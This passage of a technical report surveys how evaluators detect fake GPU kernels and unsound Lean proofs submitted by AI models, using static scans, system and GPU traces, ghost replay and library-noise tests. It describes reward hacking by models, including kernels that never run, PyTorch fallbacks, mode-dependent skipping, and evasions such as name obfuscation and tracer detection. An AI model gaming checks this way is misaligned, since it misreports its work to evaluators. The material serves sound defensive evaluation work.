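        todo += [x.id for x in ast.walk(defs[name]) if isinstance(x, ast.Name)]
calls = {ast.unparse(c.func) for name in seen
         for c in ast.walk(defs[name]) if isinstance(c, ast.Call)}
print(seen & kernels)
print({c for c in calls if c.startswith("torch.")} - {"torch.empty_like"})
```

The first line of output is `{'copy_kernel'}`, so the fake passes the reachability rule. The second is `{'torch.matmul'}`, which isn't on the allowlist. If the fake uses `a @ b` instead, the second line becomes `set()` and the fake passes both checks.

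The table shows how two rules apply to the six fakes that Tehrani and colleagues catalogued. The first is their reachability rule. The second is a thorough ban on PyTorch computation that also covers operators such as `@`.

| False kernel | What the program does | Reachability rule | Ban on PyTorch computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Calls the standard PyTorch operator | Catches it if no kernel is reachable | Catches it |
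| Identity | Computes in PyTorch, then copies the result with a kernel | Misses it | Catches it |
| No-op | Uses kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones | Misses it | Catches it if PyTorch does the real work |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and discards the result | Misses it | Catches it if PyTorch does the real work |
| Ghost optimisation | Has a branch for the kernel but always takes the PyTorch branch | Misses it | Catches it |
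| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel and never calls it | Catches it if no other kernel is reachable | Catches it if PyTorch does the real work |

A reachability check misses the ghost optimisation because it collects names from both branches of a conditional without determining which will run. In Tehrani and colleagues' example, the condition is `self._ext is None`, which is always true. To establish that, a checker would have to show that no other part of the program ever sets `self._ext`, and no analyser can settle such questions for every program.

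The ban does better in the table, but it has to cover the whole class. In the baseline example, the `forward` method calls `self.lstm(x, (h0, c0))`, which doesn't mention PyTorch, but the constructor defines `self.lstm` as a standard PyTorch layer. A thorough ban is also appropriate only for a claim that every operation is custom.

Other simple analyses catch some of the remaining cases. Many code editors warn about a variable that the program sets but never reads, which catches the simplest cases of unused output. Adding zeros is harder to detect, because an author can compute the zeros as `x - x` or read them from a file. Tehrani and colleagues use a language model to review everything that passes the reachability rule.

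Source checks are also limited because Python code can retrieve a function without spelling out its name. For example, `getattr(torch, "mat" + "mul")` returns the matrix-multiplication function. Checkers can forbid `getattr`, `exec` and similar tools, which GPU wrappers rarely need, but a submission can follow every such rule and still exploit the harness. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* describes kernels that allocate an output tensor without filling it in. If the reference program has just released its own output, the new tensor may occupy the same memory and already contain the right answers. In the source, this is an ordinary allocation, which any reasonable allowlist permits. The harness can prevent the exploit by keeping the reference output in memory until the comparison is over.

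Even with every automated check in place, Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends reading any high-scoring submission by hand.

### When honest code breaks the rules

Static rules also reject legitimate work. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to fix kernels that ran on Huawei's Ascend AI chips but gave wrong numbers. The paper's own agent repaired the faulty kernel, while a rival system wrote a new one from scratch, with three attempts at each of 27 operators.

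One scanner looked for PyTorch calls in the Python wrapper and the C++ source, and for a recognisable kernel launch. When its developers switched off cheat detection in their own agent, the agent accepted 16 repairs, two of which let the wrapper do some of the computation.

But Sun and colleagues also cleared 12 candidates that the scanner had classed as cheating, after tracing the source code from the Python entry point to the kernel launch. They confirmed only one violation. The scanner relied on the wrapper, connecting code and launch following a fixed layout, and some legitimate programs launched their kernels in another type of file or called them directly. It also didn't fully account for calls to PyTorch's C++ library that only read a tensor's shape or allocate memory.

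Eleven of the 12 false alarms were against the rival system, and the confirmed violation was by the authors' own agent. Correcting the automatic verdicts reduced their agent's lead from 33.3 to 25.9 percentage points, a change of two operators out of 27. An evaluator who tunes a checker on one system's code can easily penalise another system for its coding style. In a comparison like this, somebody should read the flagged submissions before the results count.

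During training, nobody can read every flagged kernel, so honest kernels flagged by mistake get zero reward. This may be tolerable if the prompt states the rules and the model can learn to avoid what they forbid. The ban on `try` is an example, since a kernel wrapper seldom needs it.

### Proofs in Lean

Static checks come much closer to a complete answer in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. The artifact claim is that a file contains a complete proof of a stated theorem. A small core checker, which Lean users call the kernel (it has nothing to do with GPUs), verifies each step. The nearest thing to a fallback is an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can declare a new one, even a false one:

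```lean
axiom shortcut : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := shortcut.elim
#print axioms two_eq_five
-- 'two_eq_five' depends on axioms: [shortcut]
```

The core checker accepts this theorem because anything follows from a false statement. The third line shows that the proof relies on one. According to the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's official documentation, `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used by other theorems in its proof. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three: `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. If the proof is unfinished and the author has written `sorry` in place of an argument, the list includes `sorryAx`.

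Tracing a Lean proof's dependencies works better than reachability analysis in Python because every name in a finished proof refers to one fixed definition. There are no branches to predict or functions to look up at run time, so following the names gives the exact dependencies. The claim to be a proof is also easier to satisfy honestly than the claim to be a custom kernel, because a proof can use any library theorem, while a kernel that uses cuBLAS may not count as custom.

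The list of axioms can still mislead if somebody has tampered with Lean itself. Lean lets users write programs that construct proofs, and such a program can insert a theorem without sending it to the core checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore sets out four levels of checking:

| Check | How it works | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Double check mark in the editor | The core checker has accepted the proof | Catches gaps in the theorem's own proof |
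| `#print axioms` | Lists the axioms behind the theorem | Catches added axioms and gaps in earlier theorems |
| `lean4checker --fresh` | Sends the stored proofs through the core checker again | Catches theorems inserted without checking |
| Comparator | Compares the submission with a trusted statement of the theorem and rechecks the proof outside a sandbox | Catches altered statements and malicious code |

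The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, and recommends a tool called *Comparator* for anything that may be malicious. The evaluator writes a file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Building a Lean file can execute code, so Comparator builds the submission in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what a running program can reach. It then exports the proof and checks it outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can't interfere. Comparator can also run the proof through nanoda, an independently written checker, in case the official one has a bug.

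These precautions address real failures. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three supposed proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0. Because of the bug, the `apply?` command could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the normal check, and the usual `sorry` warning didn't appear.

Several tools can now check AI-written proofs. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of unproved conjectures about integer sequences, accepted proofs only if they passed SafeVerify, an open-source checker that permits the three standard axioms and rechecks every submitted declaration. *OEIS Open* then used Comparator as a second check. Comparator confirmed every accepted solution except those to five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. It also verified two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran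 out of time or memory. The close agreement between two independent tools is good evidence that both work.

Faster tools check less. *AXLE* (2026) describes `verify_proof`, a cloud service that compares a proof with the formal statement and rejects non-standard axioms. To save time, the service doesn't recheck the whole environment, so it could wrongly accept a program that inserts an unchecked theorem. Axiom Math's documentation, *verify_proof*, acknowledges this weakness and recommends stricter tools for untrusted code.

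Searching for text patterns is still useful in Lean. SafeVerify doesn't check for `implemented_by`, a keyword that makes Lean run different code from what a definition contains, and suggests searching the source for it. This matters for proofs that use `native_decide`, a command that runs compiled code and trusts the result. Lean records that trust as an axiom, so an evaluator can see it and reject the proof. Hatfield (2026) described a benchmark that combined a list of 19 banned words with `#print axioms`, and another Lean user replied that Comparator was the recommended way to check AI-generated proofs.

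None of these tools can check whether the formal theorem expresses what its author meant. This is clearest in problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof. Suppose the task is to find all whole numbers with some property and prove the list complete. A submission can define its answer as "the set of all numbers with that property", which reduces the proof to one line. That proof uses only permitted axioms, and the core checker rightly accepts it. Axiom Math's tool doesn't examine the form of the answer, because mathematicians have no agreed definition of a proper answer.

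## Tracing which library, system and GPU calls actually execute

Reading a submission doesn't always show which code performs the computation. In the previous section, a fake that multiplied matrices with `a @ b` and copied the result with a custom kernel passed both static checks. A *trace* is a record of the functions, system calls or GPU kernels that a program executed. It easily exposes this fake, because the multiplication launches a library kernel however the author writes it.

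Evaluators can trace a program at three levels:

| Level | Typical tools | What the trace contains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System calls | strace | Files opened, network attempts, processes started | A pause at each traced call |
| Libraries | The dynamic loader's log, ltrace, CUPTI callbacks | Library files loaded, functions called | A delay at each traced function call |
| GPU | CUPTI, torch.profiler, Nsight Systems | Kernels run, with their start and end times | A small delay per kernel, which matters most for short ones |

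### System calls

strace, a standard Linux tool, runs a program and writes down each request it makes to the operating system. The command below keeps only requests that involve files, the network or other processes. The `-f` option extends the trace to processes that the submission starts.

```bash
strace -f -e trace=%file,%network,%process -o trace.txt python run.py
```

These invented lines show what a suspicious trace might contain:

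```
openat(AT_FDCWD, "/data/original.txt", O_RDONLY) = 3
execve("/usr/bin/cadical", ["cadical", "input.cnf"], ...) = 0
connect(4, {sa_family=AF_INET, sin_port=htons(443), ...}, 16) = -1 ENETUNREACH
```

In the first line, a decompressor opens a copy of the file it should be reconstructing. In the second, a supposedly new solver for logical formulas starts CaDiCaL, an existing one. In the third, a program tries to contact a web server and fails because the organiser has blocked the network. The block would have prevented the connection without the trace, but the trace also records the attempt for the organiser to see.

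An honest Python program opens many files at startup, most of them libraries, so it helps to trace a trivial submission first and look only at where the evaluated submission's trace differs.

According to the tool's manual page, *strace(1)* (2026), a traced program runs more slowly, but the option `--seccomp-bpf` reduces the slowdown by pausing the program only at the system calls being traced. A program that computes for minutes between system calls will hardly slow down. The manual also documents that a process can use the `CLONE_UNTRACED` flag to create a child that strace doesn't follow. The call that creates the child still appears in the trace, so an evaluator can search for the flag.

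A trace of system calls doesn't show the computation between them. Of the three prime-number functions at the start of this report, `borrowed` would stand out because Python has to open SymPy's files. But `worked_out` and `looked_up` would leave practically the same trace, since neither trial division nor a search through three stored numbers needs the operating system.

### Libraries and function calls

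Most Linux programs keep their libraries in separate files, so a file trace lists the libraries a program loads. These include libraries the program opens by name while running, which an import list misses. Neither method helps much with cuBLAS, because PyTorch loads it whether or not the submission uses it.

ltrace records a program's calls to functions in shared libraries. The dynamic loader, the part of Linux that connects programs to their libraries, can also log which library supplies each function if the environment variable is set to `LD_DEBUG=bindings`. The loader may make these connections before the program calls anything, so a log entry is weaker evidence that a function ran than a recorded call. ltrace usually slows a program more than strace, which records calls to the operating system, because programs call library functions far more often.

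For GPU programs, evaluators can use CUPTI, the CUDA Profiling Tools Interface. According to NVIDIA's guide to CUPTI, a tool can register a *callback*, a function that runs whenever the program enters or leaves a CUDA function and receives the arguments of the call. Callbacks help with the disguised machine code that Lin and colleagues found, because the program has to pass the decoded version to a function such as `cuModuleLoadData`, and a callback can save a copy at that moment. Honest programs load compiled kernels this way too, so the evaluator still has to examine what the program loaded.

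### GPU kernels

The most direct evidence about a claimed kernel is a list of the kernels that ran and how long each took. *Tracing*, which records the times of kernel launches, memory copies and similar events, is enough to identify a kernel. NVIDIA distinguishes it from *profiling*, which measures how a kernel uses the hardware and may have to run the kernel several times.

PyTorch's built-in profiler, `torch.profiler`, uses CUPTI to trace GPU kernels, according to PyTorch's documentation. Its `key_averages()` method groups events by name. An evaluator should add up only the kernel rows, because a PyTorch operator's row can include the time of the kernels it launched. It is also best to leave off the option that records tensor shapes, because the documentation warns that it can introduce extra tensor copies, which the submission would not make on its own.

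CUPTI has two ways to time kernels on older GPUs. In serial mode, it makes kernels run one at a time, which can change the performance of a program that normally runs several at once. In concurrent mode, it adds timing instructions to the kernels themselves, which NVIDIA says can add significant time to short kernels that consist of many blocks (groups of threads). NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can record the times in hardware with much less overhead. Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's tool for viewing traces on a timeline, also adds a fixed overhead per event, which NVIDIA says is most noticeable for frequent events that last a few microseconds or less.

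Evaluators should take the score from an untraced run and use the trace only to identify which calls ran. Memory is rarely a problem, since CUPTI's default buffers take up 9 MB and hold about 300,000 GPU events.

Programs can also bundle many kernels into a *CUDA graph* and launch them all with one call. CUPTI can trace each kernel in the graph or only the graph as a whole. Tracing only the whole graph adds less overhead, but it would not reveal a cuBLAS kernel included with the submitter's own kernels.

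### From kernel names to a verdict

This example and its times are invented. Someone submits a "custom matrix multiply" for two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. The Python code computes `a @ b`, creates an output full of zeros, and runs `copy_kernel` to copy the result into it. The trace contains three kernels, which take 970, 20 and 10 microseconds.

The share of GPU time in the submitter's own kernels is

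$$s_{\text{own}} = \frac{\sum_{k \in \text{own}} t_k}{\sum_{k \in \text{all}} t_k}$$

where $t_k$ is the running time of kernel $k$. This program computes the share for each owner and gives a verdict:

```python
trace = {"ampere_sgemm_128x128_nn": 970,
         "copy_kernel": 20,
         "void at::native::vectorized_elementwise_kernel<4>": 10}
own = {"copy_kernel"}        # names compiled from the submission
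libraries = {"ampere_sgemm": "cuBLAS", "cublas": "cuBLAS",
             "cudnn": "cuDNN", "at::native": "PyTorch"}
total, shares = sum(trace.values()), {}
for kernel, t in trace.items():
    owner = "submission" if kernel in own else next(
        (lib for text, lib in libraries.items() if text in kernel), "unknown")
    shares[owner] = shares.get(owner, 0) + t / total
print({owner: f"{s:.0%}" for owner, s in shares.items()})
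print("accept" if shares.get("submission", 0) > 0.5 else "reject")
```

The output is `{'cuBLAS': '97%', 'submission': '2%', 'PyTorch': '1%'}`, followed by `reject`. In the first kernel's name, `ampere` names a generation of NVIDIA GPUs and `sgemm` stands for single-precision matrix multiplication. PyTorch's kernel filled the output with zeros.

The list of library names needs maintenance because cuBLAS has many kernels, and which one runs depends on the GPU and matrix size. NVIDIA builds some of cuBLAS from the CUTLASS templates, which a submitter may also use, so "cutlass" in a name doesn't show whether the kernel came from cuBLAS or the submission. The program above avoids part of this ambiguity by starting with the names compiled from the submission. A kernel that matches neither list counts as "unknown" and doesn't add to the submitter's share.

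The 50% threshold only makes sense if the artifact claim is about most of the work. A claim that every operation is custom needs a threshold close to 100%.

### Requiring a Triton kernel to run

In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler rule to train models that write Triton kernels, in response to a failure in an earlier model, AutoTriton. AutoTriton's developers had given zero reward to any answer without the `@triton.jit` marker. The model learned to include a marked kernel, but its code sometimes never called it. When Liu and colleagues tested the released AutoTriton model on KernelBench's single-operation tasks (level 1), about 10% of its answers were hacks.

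One fake they show is presented as a faster LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a network's intermediate values. It defines a Triton kernel that never runs. It also reads `self.training`, a PyTorch flag for layers that behave differently during training, and skips the real computation when the flag is on. The flag is on by default, so the fake looked very fast.

Their check has three steps:

1. They modify the code that launches Triton kernels so that it records each kernel it starts.
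2. They run the submission in both training and evaluation modes, and measure the running time in each.
3. They mark the submission as incorrect if it "executes no Triton kernel in either mode".

The third step could mean that a submission fails if either mode lacks a kernel, or only if both do. The stricter reading is safer, because a program could otherwise run its kernel in one mode and skip the work in the other.

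An incorrect answer earns nothing. For a correct answer, the basic reward is 1 plus the speedup, with the speedup capped at 3. Without the check, a copy of the PyTorch reference would earn about 2 out of a possible 4, because its speedup would be about 1.

To measure the check's effect on training, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without it. They scored both versions with the check on, so hacks didn't count. The score was the share of answers on KernelBench's level 2 (short sequences of operations) that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. The model trained without the check stopped improving after about 50 training steps, while the one trained with it kept improving and scored highest of the variants they compared. This is good evidence that the check, besides helping evaluators reject fake kernels, helps a model learn to write real ones.

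In a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the check, the hacking rate fell from about 20% to 3% on level 2 and was 1.7% on level 1. These figures are weaker evidence because there is no matching run without the check, and hacking was measured with the same check the model had trained against. The measured rate would also have fallen if the model had learned to run a trivial kernel beside PyTorch.

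Liu and colleagues found such kernels, which they call *lazy optimisation*. In one example, a Triton kernel performs a simple sum while PyTorch does everything else. The kernel takes a tiny share of the GPU time, which the paper reports inconsistently as 0.014% and as a ratio of 0.0014 (0.14%). They consider this poor work, not cheating, because the kernel runs and its result matters.

To discourage lazy answers, they added the share of GPU time spent in generated kernels to the reward. A lazy answer that runs as fast as the reference still gets a reward of about 2, but one whose generated kernels take 86% of the GPU time gets 2.86. They also dropped answers with a share below 30% from the training data, kept all those above 40%, and kept a rising fraction of those in between. The proportion of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch then rose substantially, which an earlier fix for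 unstable training had not achieved on its own.

The paper's example of a better answer spends 86.15% of its GPU time in its own kernels but still uses PyTorch for a convolution. Convolutions are hard to write well in Triton, and cuDNN already has very fast ones. This answer would fail under a rule that every operation must be custom.

### Measuring whether the target language dominates

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of their work models did in the language they were told to use. Its benchmark, Atrex-Bench, has 30 operations from Alibaba's production systems, with 440 input shapes in total. The models had to write in FlyDSL, a language for AMD hardware that was almost absent from their training data. An operation counted as FlyDSL-dominant if FlyDSL kernels accounted for more than half of its accelerator time.

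| Model | Fully correct operations | FlyDSL-dominant operations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 26 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 23 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 23 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18 | 6 |

At least 12 of Qwen's 23 correct operations must have relied mostly on code other than FlyDSL. The true number could be higher, because a FlyDSL-dominant operation can still give wrong answers. Opus had more FlyDSL-dominant operations than correct ones, so at least two of its dominant operations must have given wrong answers.

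Yang and colleagues found three kinds of fallback: PyTorch operators, precompiled kernels from the hardware vendor, and kernels in another language, such as Triton. If a task requires FlyDSL, a Triton kernel doesn't qualify, even if the model wrote all of it.

The benchmark reports FlyDSL's share alongside correctness but doesn't make it a condition for passing. That suits a study of what models do when fallbacks are allowed. Some fallbacks were also very slow. On one operation, Qwen passed with PyTorch code that took about 2.8 milliseconds, roughly 29 times as long as Alibaba's production kernel. When Yang and colleagues gave the model reference kernels and repeated profiler feedback, it produced a kernel that ran almost entirely in FlyDSL and was about 1.2 times as fast as the production version.

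### Tying performance credit to observed execution

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 53 operations for Huawei's Ascend chips, makes observed execution part of the score. Compilation is worth 20 points out of 100, correct outputs 30 and performance 50. A submission gets no performance points unless the evaluator can attribute the run to the submitted kernel.

Under this formula, a correct program with no visible kernel of its own could get 50 points, compared with 75 for a genuine kernel that matches the standard implementation's speed. The rules also prohibit using an existing operator for the main computation, moving it to the CPU, or returning stored outputs. Gao and colleagues check for these violations at run time, but they do not disclose exactly what triggers the checks or report error rates.

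Evaluators allow low-level building blocks inside a kernel but not a ready-made version of the whole operation. On dedicated machines, they can also stop submissions from calling an installed kernel for the same operation, which is more reliable than recognising the kernel's name afterwards.

### Library code under another name

A submitter can use *static linking* to build a library into the program instead of loading it from a separate file. The library then doesn't appear in the list of loaded files. CUPTI can identify the library behind each memory allocation, but according to NVIDIA, it reports the main program instead if the library is statically linked. The GPU kernels normally keep their names, so the check in the constructed example would still work.

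Identifying traced calls by name fails if someone changes the names. The evaluator can prevent the simplest kind of renaming by compiling the submitted source and accepting only kernels from that build. Submissions that arrive as compiled code are harder to judge, and Gao and colleagues leave them to manual review.

A trace cannot establish who wrote a kernel. If a submitter copies open-source code and compiles it with the rest, the kernel appears in the profiler's output as part of the submission. For example, the fast FlyDSL kernel that Qwen produced with help was adapted from one in AITER, AMD's open library. That was allowed, but a claim that the kernel was written from scratch would be false, even though it accounted for close to 100% of the running time.

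### Fakes that run their own kernels

The next table applies three possible rules to the six fakes from the previous section, assuming a PyTorch operator performs the actual computation in each.

| Fake | At least one custom kernel runs | Custom kernels take over half the time | No library kernel runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, ghost optimisation, forgotten kernel | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
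| Identity, no-op | Misses it | Usually catches it | Catches it |
| Unused output | Misses it | Can miss it | Catches it |

Suppose the custom kernel in the unused-output fake takes 3,000 microseconds and the cuBLAS kernel takes 970. The custom kernel then accounts for 76% of the GPU time, even though the result of its multiplication is discarded.

A submitter can also add pointless work. If `copy_kernel` in the constructed example runs 50 times instead of once, it takes 1,000 of 1,980 microseconds, or 50.5%, and the verdict changes to `accept`. The program also becomes about half as fast, which lowers the reward when speed counts but not when the reward depends only on correctness.

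The share can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose an honest program spends 500 microseconds in custom kernels and 500 in a permitted cuDNN convolution. If its author makes the custom kernels twice as fast, their share falls from 50% to 33%, so a strict threshold would penalise the improvement.

It helps to trace the reference program as well. If the submission runs the same cuBLAS kernel as the reference, for the same 970 microseconds, the library is doing that multiplication, whatever other kernels the submission runs. The evaluator can then apply whatever rule the benchmark has on library calls. A blanket ban is too strict for most purposes, since it would also prohibit the harmless kernel that filled the output with zeros.

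Even a ban on all library calls misses a kernel that copies an answer saved from an earlier call, because the trace contains only custom code. To catch this, the evaluator needs to use fresh inputs or check whether the program ran faster than the computation allows.

### Programs that detect the tracer

A submission may be able to detect tracing. strace normally becomes the parent process of any program it starts, and the program can look up its parent. The `-D` option makes strace less visible.

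CUPTI is easier to detect because it runs inside the same process as the submission. In the older version that NVIDIA's guide describes, only one tool can subscribe at a time, so a submission could try to subscribe and learn from the error that a profiler is active. According to NVIDIA, CUDA 13.3 officially supports several subscribers for activity tracing, so this conflict no longer has to occur. A submission could also stop the trace partway through by calling the function that detaches CUPTI from the running process.

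The recorder that Liu and colleagues added to Triton has a similar weakness if the submission can modify Triton's launch code. Gao and colleagues protect the timing and profiling functions while the submission runs and reject the run if they can no longer trust the measurements.

Comparing the times of traced and untraced runs can also expose a program that behaves differently when traced. For example, a program might run a slow custom kernel when it detects a profiler and cuBLAS when it doesn't. If the traced kernels take 3,000 microseconds but an untraced call takes 1,000, the two runs can't have done the same work, because tracing a handful of kernels shouldn't add 2,000 microseconds. The submitter could avoid this mismatch by making the custom kernel as fast as cuBLAS, but would then have little reason to cheat. The test is weaker when speed doesn't count, because the program can waste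 time in the untraced run to match the traced one.

### Machines without a working profiler

Whether tracing works also depends on the machine. CUPTI can fail because the user lacks permission, the driver is too old or another tool is already attached. Hardware timing on Blackwell GPUs doesn't work in some setups, including virtual GPUs and confidential computing. If CUPTI is missing, PyTorch's profiler switches to older code instead of stopping.

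An empty trace can mean that the submission ran no GPU kernels or that the profiler didn't work. To tell which, an evaluator can first trace two known programs on the same machine, one that calls cuBLAS and one with a custom kernel. If either kernel is missing from its trace, the setup isn't ready to be used on submissions.

Other hardware needs other tools, such as `rocprofv3` for AMD and `torch_npu.profiler` for Ascend, and their coverage varies. Ascend programs can issue work through several parallel queues, called streams, but Gao and colleagues restrict submissions that do this because some software versions don't reliably show every stream.

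Where no profiler exists, an evaluator can modify the kernel launcher to record launches, as Liu and colleagues do for Triton. This needs no special support from the chip, but it misses kernels that don't go through the modified launcher, such as those in a vendor library called directly. The evaluator could therefore confirm that a custom kernel ran but couldn't calculate its share of the work.

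## Disabling the claimed component to see whether it matters

A kernel can run without affecting the output. In one of the earlier examples, a custom kernel took 76% of the GPU time, but the program discarded its result and returned the one from cuBLAS. To find out whether the output depends on a component, an evaluator can disable it, run the submission again on the same inputs and see what changes.

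### Ghost replay

Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *KernelGenBench*, apply this test to Triton kernels that language models wrote. Their benchmark has 210 operations: 110 from PyTorch, 50 from vLLM (a program for serving language models) and 50 from cuBLAS. They call the test *ghost replay*, and it has four steps:

1. Run the submission normally and save its outputs.
2. Replace the function marked `@triton.jit` in memory with one that does nothing.
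3. Run the submission again.
4. Compare the outputs. If they are identical, flag the submission as cheating.

The program below imitates the test on an ordinary processor, with Python functions in place of GPU kernels. The task is to square three numbers.

```python
import numpy as np
def square(x, out): out[:] = x * x
def copy(x, out): out[:] = x
def genuine(x):
    out = np.zeros_like(x)
    square(x, out)
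    return out
def unused(x):
    square(x, np.zeros_like(x))
    return x * x
def copier(x):
    out = np.zeros_like(x)
    copy(x * x, out)
    return out
x = np.array([1.0, 2.0, 3.0])
submissions = (genuine, unused, copier)
normal = [f(x) for f in submissions]
square = copy = lambda x, out: None      # the ghost
for f, before in zip(submissions, normal):
    same = np.array_equal(before, f(x))
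    print(f.__name__, "flagged" if same else "passes")
```

It prints `genuine passes`, `unused flagged` and `copier passes`. Without its kernel, `genuine` returns zeros, while `unused` still returns the right squares. `copier` is a fake, but it passes because its kernel, which only copies a finished result, is the only way for that result to reach the output.

Ghost replay is the second of three tiers in KernelGenBench. The first is a static scan for forbidden calls and imports, and the third uses PyTorch's profiler to confirm that a Triton kernel ran. The profiler tier works only on NVIDIA hardware, so only the first two tiers run on the benchmark's five other platforms. Ghost replay is easy to port to other chips because it only replaces a Python function.

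Together, the three tiers stopped 13 submissions when each model had one attempt per operation, and 30 when it had up to five. Judging by the paper's reported accuracies for the same six models, these were about 4% and 6% of the kernels that had passed the numerical tests. The paper breaks the counts down by model and source of operation, so it doesn't show how many of these submissions ghost replay caught. With up to five attempts, sampling stops at the first kernel that passes the numerical tests, before the checks for cheating. A flagged kernel therefore counts as a failure, even if the model's next attempt would have been genuine.

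Zang and colleagues describe two of the fakes. One was for margin ranking loss, a training penalty for ranking two items in the wrong order. The submission defined a Triton kernel for show but got its answer from PyTorch's own operator. The static scan detects the call to that operator, and ghost replay detects that the kernel makes no difference to the answer.

The other was for Huber loss, which measures the error in a set of predictions. A Triton kernel computed the error of each prediction, and PyTorch then took the mean or the sum. Only the static scan caught this one. Ghost replay passes it because disabling the kernel changes the errors and therefore their mean or sum.

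### Kernels that matter but do little

Ghost replay catches false kernels that never run or whose results go unused. Of the other kinds that Tehrani and colleagues list, it misses kernels that only copy a library's result or add zero to it. Zhou and colleagues address the copying case with a static rule. They treat a kernel as a placeholder if it calls none of Triton's computing functions and stores only values it has just loaded. They reject a submission if all the kernels it launches are placeholders, so one real kernel, however minor, is enough to satisfy this rule.

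An evaluator could also catch copying during the normal run by checking whether any kernel's inputs already contain the submission's final output. If they do, that kernel has only copied it.

When a submission has several kernels, disabling them all at once shows only that at least one matters, so disabling them one at a time is necessary to find the ones that don't matter. Replaying in both training and evaluation modes is also worthwhile, because Liu and colleagues found a fake that skipped the computation in one mode.

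For some operations, getting the same output with the kernel disabled is not evidence of cheating. KernelGenBench, for example, includes `reshape` and `unsqueeze`, which usually change only how a program indexes existing data. A legitimate implementation of these may not need a kernel at all.

### Disabling the library instead

The complementary test disables the library and leaves the submission's kernels intact. The simplest way is to forbid calls to the library. *CUDA Agent* (2026), which describes a system for training a language model to write CUDA kernels, blocks functions from `torch.nn.functional` while a submission runs.

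*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested an adaptation of these checks alongside five other validators (programs that accept or reject generated kernels). The adaptation accepted 23 of the 148 kernels that the paper's own audit rejected in one collection, the fewest of the six validators. But it also accepted 55 of 56 rejected kernels that the team had built to call cuDNN or cuBLAS for their computation, probably because the block covers one family of function names and PyTorch offers the same operations under others.

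Blocking can also break legitimate programs. Li and colleagues give the example of a task that requires custom matrix multiplication but allows a library call to add a final term.

Their audit therefore lets library calls run but replaces the results with noise:

1. Record the PyTorch operations that the reference and the submission perform, with an estimate of the work in each.
2. Set aside the operations that the task's rules allow.
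3. Select suspects from the rest. These are mainly operations of the same kind as the reference's heaviest one that do at least 5% as much work.
4. Run the submission again with the same inputs and random seed, but overwrite each suspect's result with random numbers of a similar size and spread.
5. Compare the new output $\tilde{y}$ with the normal output $y$.

The measure is the largest relative change in any entry of the output:

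$$\Delta = \max_i \frac{|y_i - \tilde{y}_i|}{\max(|y_i|,\, 10^{-12})}$$

The submission fails if $\Delta$ exceeds $10^{-3}$. When $y_i$ is close to zero, a tiny absolute change can become a huge relative one, so $\Delta$ can show that the output depends on the library but not how much of the work the library did. If the second run crashes or returns an output of a different shape, the result is inconclusive.

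An unchanged output is suspicious in ghost replay, whereas here a changed output is. An evaluator who runs both tests can get four results:

| | Output unchanged without the library | Output changes without the library |
|---|---|---|
| **Output changes without the kernel** | The submission's kernel does the work | Both contribute, as in the copying kernel and the Huber loss |
| **Output unchanged without the kernel** | Something else supplies the answer, such as a saved result | The library does the work |

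The top-right cell also includes honest submissions that use a library for a permitted step. To tell these from submissions with a copying kernel, the evaluator still needs the task's rules and some measure of how much work each part does.

Li and colleagues examined 716 records, most of them generated kernels, and found that 313 broke the rules on library use. For 299 of these, the noise test was the only evidence. In one case, the submission's custom convolution failed to compile, so its wrapper used PyTorch's instead. Replacing the PyTorch result with noise greatly changed the output, yet three of the six validators had accepted the submission. The test shows only what ran on the auditors' machine, and the custom kernel might have compiled on another.

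The noise test also caught 52 of 60 submissions that the team had built to delegate their work. Of the eight it missed, three were small matrix-vector products below the work threshold, and five used a kind of convolution the tool didn't recognise.

A program can also avoid the test by calling the library directly instead of through PyTorch. One handwritten program for part of a Llama language model did this, so the test had no PyTorch operations to replace. A GPU trace showed that cuBLAS took 99.6% of the time. The audit failed the program, but two human reviewers accepted it because it was openly described as leaving the matrix multiplications unchanged.

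Reviewers had judged 114 of the records and found that 34 broke the rules. Compared with those labels, the noise test and GPU trace together caught 29 of the 34 violations and wrongly flagged 14 other records. Li and colleagues also tried a screen based on Yang and colleagues' timing code, which flagged a submission if its own kernels took no more than half of the running time. It caught 33 violations but wrongly flagged 48 other records. Testing dependence therefore gave far fewer false alarms than measuring time shares, but missed a few more violations. The labels are an imperfect standard, because some disagreements were about the rules, as in the Llama case, and the reviewers agreed with each other on library use only 80% of the time.

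### Leftover memory and saved answers

Both tests compare two runs, so anything left over from the first run can distort the result of the second. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* describes an exploit in which leftover memory lets a fake pass. In ghost replay, leftover memory can also make an honest submission look like a fake. If the second run receives the memory that held the first run's output, the outputs match even though the disabled kernel wrote nothing.

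The same remedy works here if the harness applies it to the submission's first output. Overwriting all free memory with junk before the replay is safer still, because intermediate results can also contain the answer.

Operations that modify their inputs need similar care. KernelGenBench includes `zero_`, which sets every entry of an existing tensor to zero. If the second run receives the tensor that the first run zeroed, the result will be correct even though the kernel is disabled, so the harness has to restore the inputs before the second run. It also has to reset the random seed for operations such as `bernoulli`, which draws random numbers. Otherwise, the two runs differ by chance and a fake kernel passes the check.

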